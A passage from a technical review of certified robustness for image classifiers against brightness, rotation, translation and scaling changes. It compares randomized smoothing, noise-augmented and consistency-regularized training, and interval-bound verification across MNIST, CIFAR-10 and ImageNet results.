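| Blur with squared radius 36 | Exponential, mean 10 | 98.6% |
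| Contrast reduced to 60%, brightness raised by 0.4 | Gaussian, σ = 0.4 for each | 99.9% |
| Translation by 100 pixels | Gaussian, σ = 30 pixels | 99.96% |

An undefended network could be accurate enough to get a brightness certificate and still fail every certificate for a combination of transformations, such as the one for which Li and colleagues measured 0.0%.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotation is not resolvable, because each rotation recomputes the pixel values. Li and colleagues handle it without random rotations at test time. They rotate the image to closely spaced angles across the attack range. At each angle, they add Gaussian noise to the pixels and estimate p_A from up to 10,000 noisy copies. The formula then converts p_A into an ℓ2 radius around the rotated image within which the smoothed label cannot change. If the images at neighbouring angles are close enough, the regions within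 these radii also cover all the angles between them.

To check this, they need the largest distance M between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sampled angle. They call M the maximum interpolation error, although it includes the picture's movement as well as resampling effects. The proof succeeds if the top label is the same at every sampled angle and M < R, where R is the smallest radius found across those angles.

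Li and colleagues can't compute M by trying every angle, so they measure the distances at many finer steps between the sampled angles and add a margin for what could happen between those steps. The margin depends on how quickly the pixels can change as the picture turns, so it is larger for pixels far from the centre, which move further, and for pixels near strong edges. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 sampled angles with 200 finer steps. They run the network only at the sampled angles, and they can reuse M for any network because it depends only on the picture.

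They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because corners that enter or leave the frame would cause sudden jumps in pixel values. This removes about a fifth of a square picture. The base classifier must therefore recognise a panda in a picture that is tilted, noisy and missing its corners. Scaling works in much the same way, with extra steps for the jumps that its black borders cause.

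The noise has to be heavy enough for R to exceed M. With 10,000 copies per angle, R cannot exceed about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at the noise level of 0.5 used on ImageNet. Sampling more angles would reduce M, so weaker noise would be enough, but every new angle requires more noisy copies. The amount of noise the network has to tolerate therefore depends partly on computing time. If the attacker may also change the brightness, this uses up part of the radius R.

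### Worst-case failures and average accuracy

For brightness, blur and the other resolvable transformations, the attacks that Li and colleagues ran on undefended networks are a poor guide to p_A. An attack can succeed by finding a narrow range of mislabelled shifts that affects few random copies, so a network's p_A can be higher than the attack results suggest.

Testing with attacks can also make a network look better than it is. Suppose a network is right for every brightness shift within ±0.4 and wrong beyond. No attack within that range succeeds, but with σ = 0.4 the network labels only 68.3% of the random copies correctly, so the certificate covers shifts of only about ±0.19.

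The undefended ImageNet network kept 19.6% accuracy after 100 random brightness shifts. This figure does not measure how many pictures the network would classify correctly on 84.1% of their copies. Some of the pictures that failed may have done so only within a narrow range of shifts, and some that passed may fail just outside the tested range. Accuracy after a single random shift would be a closer measure if the shifts were drawn from the smoothing distribution, which extends beyond ±0.4.

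Worst-case failures matter more for rotation because the method averages over pixel noise but not over angles. A wrong label or too small a radius at one sampled angle is enough to prevent a certificate, so Li and colleagues save time by stopping at the first angle that fails. However, their attacks on undefended networks used rotated images without noise, while the certificate depends on noisy ones.

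Mohapatra and colleagues took networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained without noise, smoothed them with pixel noise and measured the accuracy for each class. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy was 78% without smoothing and 10% at a noise level of 0.25. At 0.5, the level that Li, Weber and colleagues used for rotation and scaling, at least three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at least three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy already at 0.25.

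This is strong evidence that a base classifier for these rotation certificates needs some way to handle noise, through training or otherwise. It provides little evidence about brightness, because a random brightness shift changes all the pixels together and leaves edges and textures intact, whereas pixel noise obscures them.

### How smoothing shrinks the region of a class

Mohapatra and colleagues also explain why smoothing lowers accuracy even on unaltered images. Every classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. When an input is near the border of its region, many of its random copies fall on the other side, so the smoothed classifier may give it a different label. Strong enough noise always shrinks a bounded region, and even stronger noise makes it vanish.

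Their analysis of the case with one parameter fits the brightness example. If the region is all shifts within ±R and there are two labels, the region shrinks at any noise level and vanishes once σ exceeds about 1.48R. For R = 0.3, it shrinks to the ±0.19 mentioned above at σ = 0.4 and vanishes at σ = 0.44. At σ = 0.4, a network that is right only within ±0.27 gets no certificate.

The theorems for many dimensions concern noise on every pixel. A ball-shaped region of radius R in d dimensions vanishes at the latest when σ exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of labels. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that, with two labels, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. Another theorem covers unbounded regions that fit inside a narrow enough cone. These regions shrink by an amount proportional to σ but do not vanish.

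All pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a ball of radius √d/2 around a uniform grey. According to the theorem, a region within this ball cannot yield any certificate once σ is above about 0.71, regardless of the number of pixels. Yet networks trained with noise do get certificates at higher σ. On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found an average certified radius of 0.50 at σ = 1, counting misclassified pictures as zero. The decision regions of these networks must therefore extend well beyond the set of valid pictures. One way to understand the training is that it teaches the network to keep giving the right label far from any natural picture.

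Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the training enlarges the regions of compact classes more than those of spread-out ones, which partly offsets the shrinking but can let some classes crowd out others at high noise levels. Class accuracies in their noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 67% to 94% at σ = 0.12 and from 22% to 73% at σ = 1, where cats were the worst class. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each picture at a time, instead of one, narrowed the gap in most cases. Using 50 copies made it much wider, and at σ = 0.5 one class had 0% accuracy while another had 87%.

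A single certified accuracy can hide such differences between classes. The average radius for correctly classified pictures grew with the noise, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3, but at σ = 3 no class had an average accuracy above 41%. These experiments used pixel noise, so they apply most directly to rotation and scaling. It is an open question whether random brightness shifts cause similar differences.

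### When noise in training helps

If smoothing shrinks regions, training with noise could shrink them again. Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that this can happen and that training with noise therefore does not always help.

The analysis covers a problem with two labels, 0 and 1, on a bounded set of inputs. The learner is ideal and recovers the true label probabilities exactly, either for the original data or for data with added noise. The training noise has strength α and the smoothing noise has strength β. The excess risk is the difference between the error rates of the smoothed classifier and the original classifier on unaltered inputs.

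The result depends on the interference distance, which measures how far apart the separate regions with label 1 are. In the first theorem, these regions are balls, and the noise is uniform within a radius smaller than the distance between any two of them. Each region then shrinks independently of the others, first from training with noise and again from smoothing, and the excess risk is always higher than without training noise.

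A second theorem gives an upper limit on the excess risk for regions of any shape. This limit rises with both α and β, which suggests that training without noise would be best. Pal and Sulam show that the limit is tight for the well-separated balls, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the data.

Their third theorem shows that training noise can help when the regions are close together. For example, two intervals with label 1 might be separated by a narrow gap with label 0. Enough smoothing makes the classifier predict 0 everywhere, including on both intervals, because the surroundings also have label 0. Training with noise first fills the gap with label 1, since most of the noisy points that land there come from the two intervals. The combined region is then wide enough to keep label 1 after smoothing, and the classifier is wrong only in the gap. The benefit disappears if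 the gap is too wide for the training noise to fill.

In simulations with randomly placed discs on a 100 by 100 square, training noise never helped at an interference distance of 3. At smaller distances, it helped once the smoothing was strong enough. Pal and Sulam then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many levels of pixel noise between 0 and 1. Training with some noise always gave a lower error than training with none, and the best amount did not necessarily equal the smoothing noise. They take this to suggest that the classes in real image data lie close together.

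That may be right, but the ideal learner leaves out Cohen and colleagues' simpler explanation, that the training data of a network trained only on clean images contains nothing like a noisy one. Pal and Sulam extend their first theorem to learners that are slightly wrong, but an error that stays small everywhere doesn't describe well a network whose accuracy collapses under noise. Their theorems show that training with noise isn't mathematically necessary for smoothing to work well, but not that an ordinary image network can do without it.

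*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) similarly separates smoothing from training with noise. Smoothing provides the certificate, while training with noise reduces the set of functions the network can fit to the training data. This makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less expressive, and brings its test accuracy closer to its training accuracy.

Both analyses concern noise added directly to the input, not random brightness shifts or rotations. Pal and Sulam also measure errors on unaltered inputs, not certified accuracy. An image that the smoothed classifier mislabels cannot count towards certified accuracy. But a lower error on unaltered images does not guarantee higher certified accuracy, because the classifier can label an image correctly by too small a margin to certify it over the whole attack range.

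## How the training is done

Augmentation training differs from ordinary training in one respect: the network sees a randomly transformed copy of each picture instead of the picture itself. The label stays the same, because a brightened or tilted panda is still a panda. For one picture x with label y, a training step goes like this:

1. Draw a random parameter ε, such as a brightness shift, from the training distribution.
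2. Compute the transformed picture φ(x, ε).
3. Run it through the network to get a probability for each label.
4. Compute the loss from the probability of the correct label y.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p(y | φ(x, ε)). It is 0 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 100%, about 0.69 at 50%, and about 3.0 at 5%. Each update averages the loss over a batch of images, and each image gets a new random parameter ε every time it is used.

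Certification happens after training, with the weights fixed, using the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The procedure uses 100 random copies of a picture to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to estimate how often the base classifier gives that label. Reusing the first 100 would bias the estimate, because they determined which label to test. On ImageNet, certifying a picture took 110 seconds, while labelling one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

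### Why a low training loss helps the smoothed classifier

This kind of training began with pixel noise. Lecuyer and colleagues, who proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defence, trained their base classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues did the same, using equal amounts of noise for training and smoothing. They trained on noisy pictures because these hardly overlap with natural ones. That reason is weaker for brightness, because with a standard deviation of 0.4, about a fifth of the random shifts are smaller than 0.1, and the resulting pictures look much like ordinary photographs.

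There is also a mathematical reason to train this way, which follows from Jensen's inequality. The smoothed classifier uses q(y | x), the average probability of the correct label over the random copies. Because −ln is a convex function, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average:

E[−ln p(y | φ(x, ε))] ≥ −ln E[p(y | φ(x, ε))] = −ln q(y | x).

The augmentation loss is an upper limit on the loss of the smoothed model, so reducing it lowers that limit. Suppose the network gives the correct label, "panda", a probability of 0.9 on one transformed copy of an image and 0.5 on another. The augmentation loss is the average of the two losses, 0.40. The smoothed model's loss is the loss for the average probability of 0.7, which is 0.36. The two losses are equal only if the network gives the correct label the same probability on every copy.

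Certification counts labels rather than averaging probabilities, but a similar argument applies. When the network mislabels a copy, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so the loss on that copy is at least 0.69. The share of mislabelled copies therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss is below 0.11, at least 84.1% of the copies are labelled correctly, which is enough to certify a brightness shift of 0.4 at a standard deviation of 0.4, ignoring the sampling margin. Certifying a translation of 100 pixels at a standard deviation of 30 would require an average loss below 0.0003.

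These limits are pessimistic because correct but low-confidence predictions also add to the loss. They apply only to the images used to measure the loss, and a network can do worse on new ones.

### Penalising disagreement between copies

The augmentation loss treats every copy separately. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) adds a penalty when the network's outputs vary between noisy copies of the same picture. The paper divides a smoothed classifier's failures into wrong labels and correct labels whose certified radius is too small. Training cannot easily reduce the second kind directly, because a small change in the weights usually changes none of the copies' labels, so the label count provides no gradient. But if the network's output is identical on all copies, they all get the same label and the radius is as large as sampling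 allows.

Let F(x + δ) be the list of label probabilities for a copy with noise δ, and F̂(x) the average of these lists over the copies. The full loss is

L = E[CE(y, F(x + δ)) + λ · CE(F̂(x), F(x + δ))],

where CE(a, b) = −Σ aₖ ln bₖ is the cross-entropy between a target a and an output b. The first term is the augmentation loss. The second compares each copy's output with the average, and λ sets its weight.

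The second term is the sum of a divergence and an entropy. The divergence is zero when all copies have the same output, and the entropy is zero when their average output puts all its probability on one label. The entropy matters because a network can be consistent by giving every label the same probability. Jeong and Shin tried two alternatives without the entropy, one penalising only the divergence and the other penalising the squared difference between two outputs. Both improved robustness on MNIST, but when weighted heavily, they often pushed the outputs towards equal probabilities.

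Two copies per picture are usually enough. On MNIST, networks trained with four or eight copies did almost equally well, with a slight gain at the highest noise level. With only one copy, the divergence term in Jeong and Shin's formula vanishes but the rest of the penalty remains, although they say the whole penalty vanishes.

Setting λ too high can ruin accuracy. At λ = 40 on MNIST, training often produced a classifier much like one that gives every image the same label. It had the maximum radius for any input, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

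### Searching for bad cases and enlarging the radius

A base classifier can also be trained on images deliberately changed to be harder to classify. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, searches for a small pixel change that raises the smoothed classifier's loss, then trains on the changed image with noise added. In one setting that Jeong and Shin tested, each search took ten steps with eight noisy copies per step. Engstrom and colleagues similarly train on the worst of ten rotations and translations, but without smoothing.

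MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, trains the network to enlarge the radius without searching for an attack. It replaces the counted labels in the radius formula with average probabilities, which makes the formula differentiable. It needs many noisy copies of each picture to train stably, and in Jeong and Shin's test it used about three times as much memory as the other methods.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a pixel-noise level of 0.5. Misclassified pictures count as zero in the average certified radius, and the training times are for one graphics card.

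| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average certified radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.7% | 0.525 | 4.6 hours |
| Random noise with consistency penalty, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 0.737 | 8.7 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 0.691 | 14.1 hours |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 0.717 | 23.1 hours |

With λ = 10, the consistency penalty gave a radius of 0.725 and an accuracy of 64.8%, so most of the gain in radius came with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. But SmoothAdv did better in some settings. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 1.0, the best SmoothAdv model had a radius of 0.785, compared with 0.744 for MACER and 0.742 for the consistency penalty. Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv gave the largest radius in that setting, 0.799. SmoothAdv was also slightly ahead on ImageNet at both noise levels tested.

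Jeong and Shin object that SmoothAdv and MACER reward the network for being confident on each copy, although a certificate depends only on whether each copy gets the correct label. A copy correctly classified as a panda with 51% probability counts as much towards the certificate as one classified with 99%. For one MNIST picture, they show that their network was less confident than the others but more consistent. Their augmentation loss also rewards confidence, so the methods differ in degree.

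They also tested an older method called stability training, which compares the label only with the network's output on the clean picture and penalises the network if its output on a noisy copy differs. The average radius was 0.521, almost the same as from training with random noise alone. The network therefore does not have to be trained to match the label on noisy copies, though this method still uses them during training.

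More recent work on pixel noise has added networks as well as changing the loss. According to Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the best certified accuracy for small pixel changes comes from using diffusion models (a type of image generator) to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. For their own method, they trained a second network to choose the noise level for each picture, because low noise works better for small radii and high noise for large ones.

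Sun and colleagues made training labels for this second network by using a fixed classifier to estimate each picture's certified radius at several noise levels, with only 100 noisy copies per level. They labeled each picture with the level that gave the largest radius. The second network needs smoothing too, because the certificate holds only where the chosen noise level stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The method takes about 60% more computation at test time than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6 to 20.0% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods that vary the noise by picture. These results concern pixel noise, so they don't show which training works best for brightness or rotation.

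### The recipe of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues combined random transformations with Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty, always at λ = 10. They trained a small seven-layer network from scratch for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, on MNIST, and a 110-layer network for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.01 and fell to a tenth of its value every 50 epochs.

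For ImageNet, Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks that others had trained, using only two epochs and a learning rate of 0.001. The models for brightness, contrast, blur and translation started from an undefended network, so the training that Li and colleagues consider necessary for robustness can be a short adjustment of an existing network. The models for rotation and scaling started from a network that others had already made robust to pixel noise, so the two epochs account for only part of those models' noise training.

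The table lists the random changes in training and at certification. For brightness, contrast and pixel noise, the number is the standard deviation.

| Dataset and attack range | In training | In smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, blur with squared radius up to 36 | Exponential, mean 10 | Same |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | Gaussian, 0.4 | Same |
| ImageNet, translation up to 100 pixels | Gaussian, 30 pixels | Same |
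| ImageNet, contrast and brightness ±40% | Gaussian, 0.4 for each | Same |
| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness ±40% | Gaussian, 0.4 for each | Gaussian, 0.6 for each |
| MNIST, contrast and brightness ±50% | Gaussian, 0.6 for each | Gaussian, 1.0 for each |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 30° | Uniform angles within 35°, pixel noise 0.05, brightness 0.2 | Pixel noise 0.05 |
| ImageNet, rotation within 30° | Uniform angles within 35°, pixel noise 0.5, brightness 0.2 | Pixel noise 0.5 |
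| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | Uniform factors from 0.65 to 1.35, pixel noise 0.5, brightness 0.3 | Pixel noise 0.5 |

For contrast and brightness on the two smaller datasets, smoothing uses stronger random changes than training does. Li and colleagues found by experiment that this improves certified accuracy for large attack ranges. Stronger smoothing can help because the certificate then requires a smaller share of correct copies. For an attack that reduces the contrast to 60% and raises the brightness by 0.4, increasing both standard deviations from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the required share from 99.9% to 98.6%, so the base classifier may make about eleven times as many errors.

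But the copies drawn at 0.6 are also harder to classify. About 18% of their brightness shifts are larger than 0.8, compared with under 5% at 0.4, the level used in training. Drawing at 0.6 therefore helps only if the network is still accurate on these larger shifts. Li and colleagues don't explain why they kept the training at 0.4, but stronger changes would probably make it harder for the network to learn at all.

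Rotation is different because its certificate checks fixed angles, and a failure at 29 degrees counts as much as one at 2 degrees, so it makes sense to draw the training angles uniformly instead of from a bell curve centred on zero. The extra five degrees in training probably keep the ends of the attack range away from the edge of the training range. The other rotation and scaling models have similar margins, such as 12.5 degrees in training for an attack range of 10 degrees.

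Li and colleagues included random brightness changes in the rotation training because they used the same model to certify both rotation alone and rotation combined with brightness changes. Certifying rotation alone does not require handling brightness changes, so training on them may have reduced the model's accuracy.

The pixel noise is ten times stronger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Larger pictures have more pixels that change between neighbouring angles, so the certificate must cover a larger ℓ2 distance.

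Li and colleagues also trained models for a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast. They added weak pixel noise during training only, hoping it would help with corruptions the models had not been trained for, such as fog and snow. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.05 on MNIST, and is not used in computing the certificate.

### One training step for a rotated picture

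For example, training the ImageNet rotation model on a photograph of a panda might use two random copies. The first is turned by 20 degrees and brightened by 0.1, and the second is turned by −31 degrees and darkened by 0.2. In both, everything outside the central circle is black, and every pixel value gets its own random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the distance from black to white. Li and colleagues don't state how many copies they used per picture, so this example uses two, as Jeong and Shin usually did.

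To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three labels. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Panda | Monkey | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second copy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The augmentation loss is the average of −ln 0.7 and −ln 0.5, which is 0.52. For the consistency penalty, the cross-entropy between the average output and each copy's output is 0.93 for the first copy and 0.92 for the second. Their mean is 0.92, and multiplying by λ = 10 gives 9.24. The total loss is 9.77.

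Only 0.26 of this comes from disagreement between the copies. Most of the rest, 8.98, comes from the entropy of the average, because the network gives substantial probability to both "panda" and "monkey". Gradient descent on the full loss pushes the score for "panda" up on both copies, more than twice as strongly on the second.

A high λ can be dangerous because a confident mistake can have a lower loss than a low-confidence correct answer. In the same example, if the network assigned "monkey" a 90% probability for both copies and the other labels 5% each, the augmentation loss would rise to 3.00, but the total would be only 6.94. A confident correct answer has an even lower loss, and a network that already recognises most pictures is more likely to move towards it, which may be one advantage of fine-tuning an existing network.

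The update uses the average gradient over a batch of 128 photographs. Training runs for two epochs, so this panda appears only twice, at four angles in all. Most of what the network learns about rotated pictures has to come from the other 1.28 million photographs.

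## What other certification methods found

Li and colleagues applied the same certificate to an undefended network and one trained on transformed images. Most other groups certified only networks trained on transformed images, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. Fischer and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect by smoothing undefended networks over random rotations, though without a valid proof. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) also came closer, by comparing augmentation training with training aimed directly at the certificate.

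### Undefended networks smoothed over rotations

Fischer and colleagues smoothed ordinary classifiers over 1,000 randomly rotated or shifted copies of each picture. They set the standard deviation of the random changes equal to the attacker's limit. To attack a picture, they drew 100 random transformations from the attack range and kept the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset and attack range | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Smoothed, attacked |
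|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 30° | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet, rotation within 30° | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST, translation up to 4 pixels | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, translation up to 4 pixels | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| ImageNet, translation up to 20 pixels | 76% | 65% | 75% |

On ImageNet, smoothing recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the attacks. The right label usually won the vote among the randomly rotated copies, even though an attacked picture may already be tilted by 30 degrees and the random rotations tilt many of the copies further. An undefended network must therefore be much more accurate on average across rotated copies than at the worst angle.

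The last column probably overstates the robustness of the smoothed classifiers. Fischer and colleagues tested both classifiers on the same attacked pictures, which they seem to have chosen using the undefended network's loss. If so, they did not search for angles that fool the smoothed classifier.

They also applied the radius formula to 30 pictures from each dataset, although rotation does not meet its assumptions. The median radius was about 19 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 27 degrees on ImageNet. When they rotated each picture at random within its radius, the label changed for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 pictures and one of the 30 ImageNet pictures.

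The failures came from resampling, not from a lack of training. When Fischer and colleagues blacked out the corners of the images and retrained the networks on them, the number of CIFAR-10 failures fell from 14 to 10. They then replaced the two successive rotations, the attacker's and the random one, with a single rotation by the sum of the angles. This resamples the pixels only once, and all the failures disappeared.

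Undefended networks thus labelled rotated copies consistently enough to give sizeable radii. This counts against the strict reading of Li and colleagues' claim, under which no useful certificate exists without augmentation training. But the test covered only 30 images per dataset and checked them with random rotations. A radius also shows only that the label stays the same, and the label may be wrong.

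### Valid certificates for rotation

To obtain a real proof, Fischer and colleagues limit the difference between rotating a picture twice and rotating it once:

ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

Here T rotates an image and resamples it, γ is the attacker's angle, and β is the random angle. When the ℓ2 norm of ε is at most E, the proof works if the classifier that labels each rotated copy keeps its label under every pixel change with ℓ2 norm at most E. Fischer and colleagues build such a classifier by smoothing the base classifier with pixel noise.

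The method uses two layers of smoothing. For each random angle, it labels thousands of noisy copies and counts the angle as an error unless the certified pixel radius is at least E. The larger of two CIFAR-10 runs used 200 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, for a total of three million copies and almost six minutes per picture.

The inner layer makes training necessary, because undefended networks cope much worse with heavy pixel noise than with rotation. Fischer and colleagues used SmoothAdv to train every network they certified on rotated and noisy pictures. Their ImageNet network was 38% accurate on unaltered pictures, half the accuracy of the undefended one. They did not try to certify an undefended network this way, so the effect of the training is unknown.

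The certificate also depends on a good value for E. For small pictures, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit on the error over all the angles an attacker might choose. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.55 covers at least 99% of pictures. This calculation takes too long on ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among ten random attacker angles instead. Their ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random. Fischer and colleagues say the full calculation gives similar values.

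A larger error limit E covers more pictures but makes them harder to certify. An E of 0.95 covers at least 75% of ImageNet pictures and gives a certified accuracy of 12% for rotations within 30 degrees. Raising E to 1.35 covers 99% of pictures but halves the certified accuracy to 6%. Estimating E separately for each picture gives 16% but uses four times as many random angles.

The same method certified 61% on Restricted ImageNet, a version with ten broad classes, compared with 9% on the full dataset at the same E of 1.20. Images are the same size in both, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base classifier's robustness, rather than image size, limits the method. The original conference paper reported 73% for Restricted ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues give the 61% figure in a corrected version, where they thank Weber and Li, two of the TSS researchers, for pointing out a programming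 error.

All these certificates start from the original picture, but in practice a classifier may receive only a picture that someone has already rotated. For this case, Fischer and colleagues calculate the range of values each original pixel could have had, then bound the interpolation error over all possible originals. On MNIST pictures attacked with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was right on 82%, and they could prove for 81% that it gave the rotated picture the same label as the original. On ImageNet, the method gives an error bound E of around 40, but E would have to be at most 2 to be usable.

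### More transformations, the same training

In *GSmooth* (2022), Hao, Ying and colleagues criticised the earlier smoothing methods for covering only simple, resolvable transformations. This is not quite right, because Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both certify rotation, which is not resolvable. *GSmooth* uses a second neural network to represent more complicated transformations.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) also covers resolvable transformations but allows more combinations of them. It bounds how fast the smoothed probability of the right label can fall as the attacker changes the parameter, then adds up the possible losses from no change to the full attack. For a brightness shift with Gaussian noise, this gives the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

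Other cases may have no such formula, so Korzh and colleagues search for the worst base classifier numerically. They draw many random parameters, sort them by how quickly the attack changes their probability density, and assign the label to those at one end of the list. This is a numerical version of the Neyman–Pearson argument. It also works for gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power, and for contrast changes combined with translation. The approximation adds some error, which they consider insignificant with enough samples.

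Korzh and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks almost exactly as Li and colleagues did, taking 3 to 18 hours on one graphics card. They did not report the certified accuracy of an undefended network.

For brightness shifts of up to 40% on ImageNet, they certify 69% of pictures, compared with 68% for Li and colleagues' method and 67% for *GSmooth* in their own tests. With 500 test pictures, the differences between the three methods are too small to matter.

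The larger gaps in their comparison are harder to interpret. For translations of up to 56 pixels, they report 49% for their method and 28% for Li and colleagues'. But they note that the two conditions coincide for additive transformations such as translation, so a better certificate probably doesn't explain the gap.

For translation combined with brightness changes of up to 20%, the figures are 46% and 2%. The 46% is hard to reconcile with the formula. A shift of 56 pixels in both directions with the largest brightness change lies 2.69 standard deviations from the original picture, but the paper's 1,000 copies can certify a distance of at most about 2.43. The paper's statement that *GSmooth* does not scale to large datasets is also puzzling, since the paper reports ImageNet results for it.

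Training on random transformations works less well when transformations are combined. Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracy of 68% for contrast changes of up to 40%, and 49% for translation alone. When they combine contrast changes of up to 20% with translations of up to 25 pixels, certified accuracy falls to 9%, although both ranges are narrower. They explain that the smoothed probability of the right label is then often below one half. Even after the training, the base classifier mislabels too many of an image's transformed copies for the image to be certified.

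### When an accurate network defeats the verifier

Other certification methods calculate limits on everything the network could output for a range of inputs, so they have no sampling error and need no random copies at test time. Yang and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which represents each pixel by a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits through the network layer by layer.

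Suppose the input intervals to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the output intervals have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r. Because of the absolute value, the effects of positive and negative weights on the half-widths cannot cancel, even when the inputs always change together.

Interval arithmetic can fail to certify the classifier that cancels brightness shifts by subtracting each picture's average pixel value. If the shift can be anything within ±0.1, interval arithmetic gives each pixel a range of ±0.1 and the average the same range. After the subtraction, the calculated range for each pixel is almost ±0.2, although the true value does not change. Later layers can widen the range further. A network can therefore be accurate on every transformed image and still fail certification. Smoothing would avoid this problem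 because it only counts the labels of the copies.

Splitting the attack range into small pieces makes the intervals narrower. For rotations within 2 degrees, Yang and colleagues used pieces of 0.001 degrees, or 4,000 in all. To make each piece easier to certify, they also changed the training. Their loss for one picture is

L = κ · CE(y, f(x_θ)) + (1 − κ) · CE(y, f̂(x_{θ±ν})).

The first term is the ordinary augmentation loss at a random parameter θ. The second term covers a small interval around θ, and f̂ combines the lowest possible score for the correct label over that interval with the highest possible score for each other label. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so their method begins as augmentation training and gradually adds a penalty for loose bounds.

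They tested the penalty on a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. One network was trained only with augmentation, using rotations of up to 2 degrees. A second also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to prevent overfitting. The third used a version of the loss above for numerical predictions. The same verifier then certified all three for rotations within 2 degrees.

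| Training | Average error | Certified average error | Width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Augmentation and bound penalty | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

For the first network, the certificate allows any steering angle from −90 to 90 degrees, so it guarantees nothing. The cause is probably loose bounds, because a network trained on such rotations is unlikely to turn the wheel that far when the picture tilts slightly. Yang and colleagues measured the ordinary error only on unrotated pictures, however. They describe their training as improving both accuracy and certification. This is true compared with the first network, but the dropout network has a lower ordinary error than theirs.

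The experiment shows that augmentation alone was not enough for this verifier. It does not measure how much augmentation contributes, because all three networks were trained on rotated images.

### A more precise verifier or different training

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with DeepG, a slower but more precise verifier by Balunović and colleagues (2019). DeepG bounds each pixel with functions of the transformation's parameters, so the bounds retain some information about how pixels change together. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues trained networks on randomly transformed images and on worst-case pixel perturbations, but without a penalty for loose bounds.

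One MNIST test combined rotations of up to 5 degrees with 5% changes in scale and contrast and a tiny change in brightness. DeepG certified 34% of images for its network, while Yang and colleagues certified 92.6% for theirs. Both networks were about 99% accurate on unaltered images. DeepG took 155 seconds to certify an image, and Yang and colleagues' verifier took about 0.005 seconds.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network to be certifiable is more effective than making the verifier more precise. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is mixed. For rotations within 10 degrees, their method and DeepG each certified 65% of the same 100 pictures, although Yang and colleagues' network was more accurate on unaltered pictures (80.5% compared with 71.2%). For a combination of small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, their method certified 49% of those pictures and DeepG certified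 43%. Because the two methods differ in both training and verifier, these tests cannot separate the effects of the two, unlike the steering experiment.

### Comparing the results

The table lists results for trained networks. "Transformations" means random changes of the kind to be certified.

| Method | Training | Change and range | Dataset | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Transformations, SmoothAdv | Rotation within 30° | MNIST | 90% |
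| DeepG | Transformations, worst-case pixel changes | Rotation within 30° | MNIST | 86% |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformations, bound penalty | Rotation within 30° | MNIST | 94.2% |
| Fischer and colleagues | Transformations, SmoothAdv | Rotation within 10° | CIFAR-10 | 37% |
| DeepG | Transformations, worst-case pixel changes | Rotation within 10° | CIFAR-10 | 65% |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformations, bound penalty | Rotation within 10° | CIFAR-10 | 63.2% |
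| Fischer and colleagues | Transformations, SmoothAdv | Rotation within 30°, random attacks only | ImageNet | 16% |
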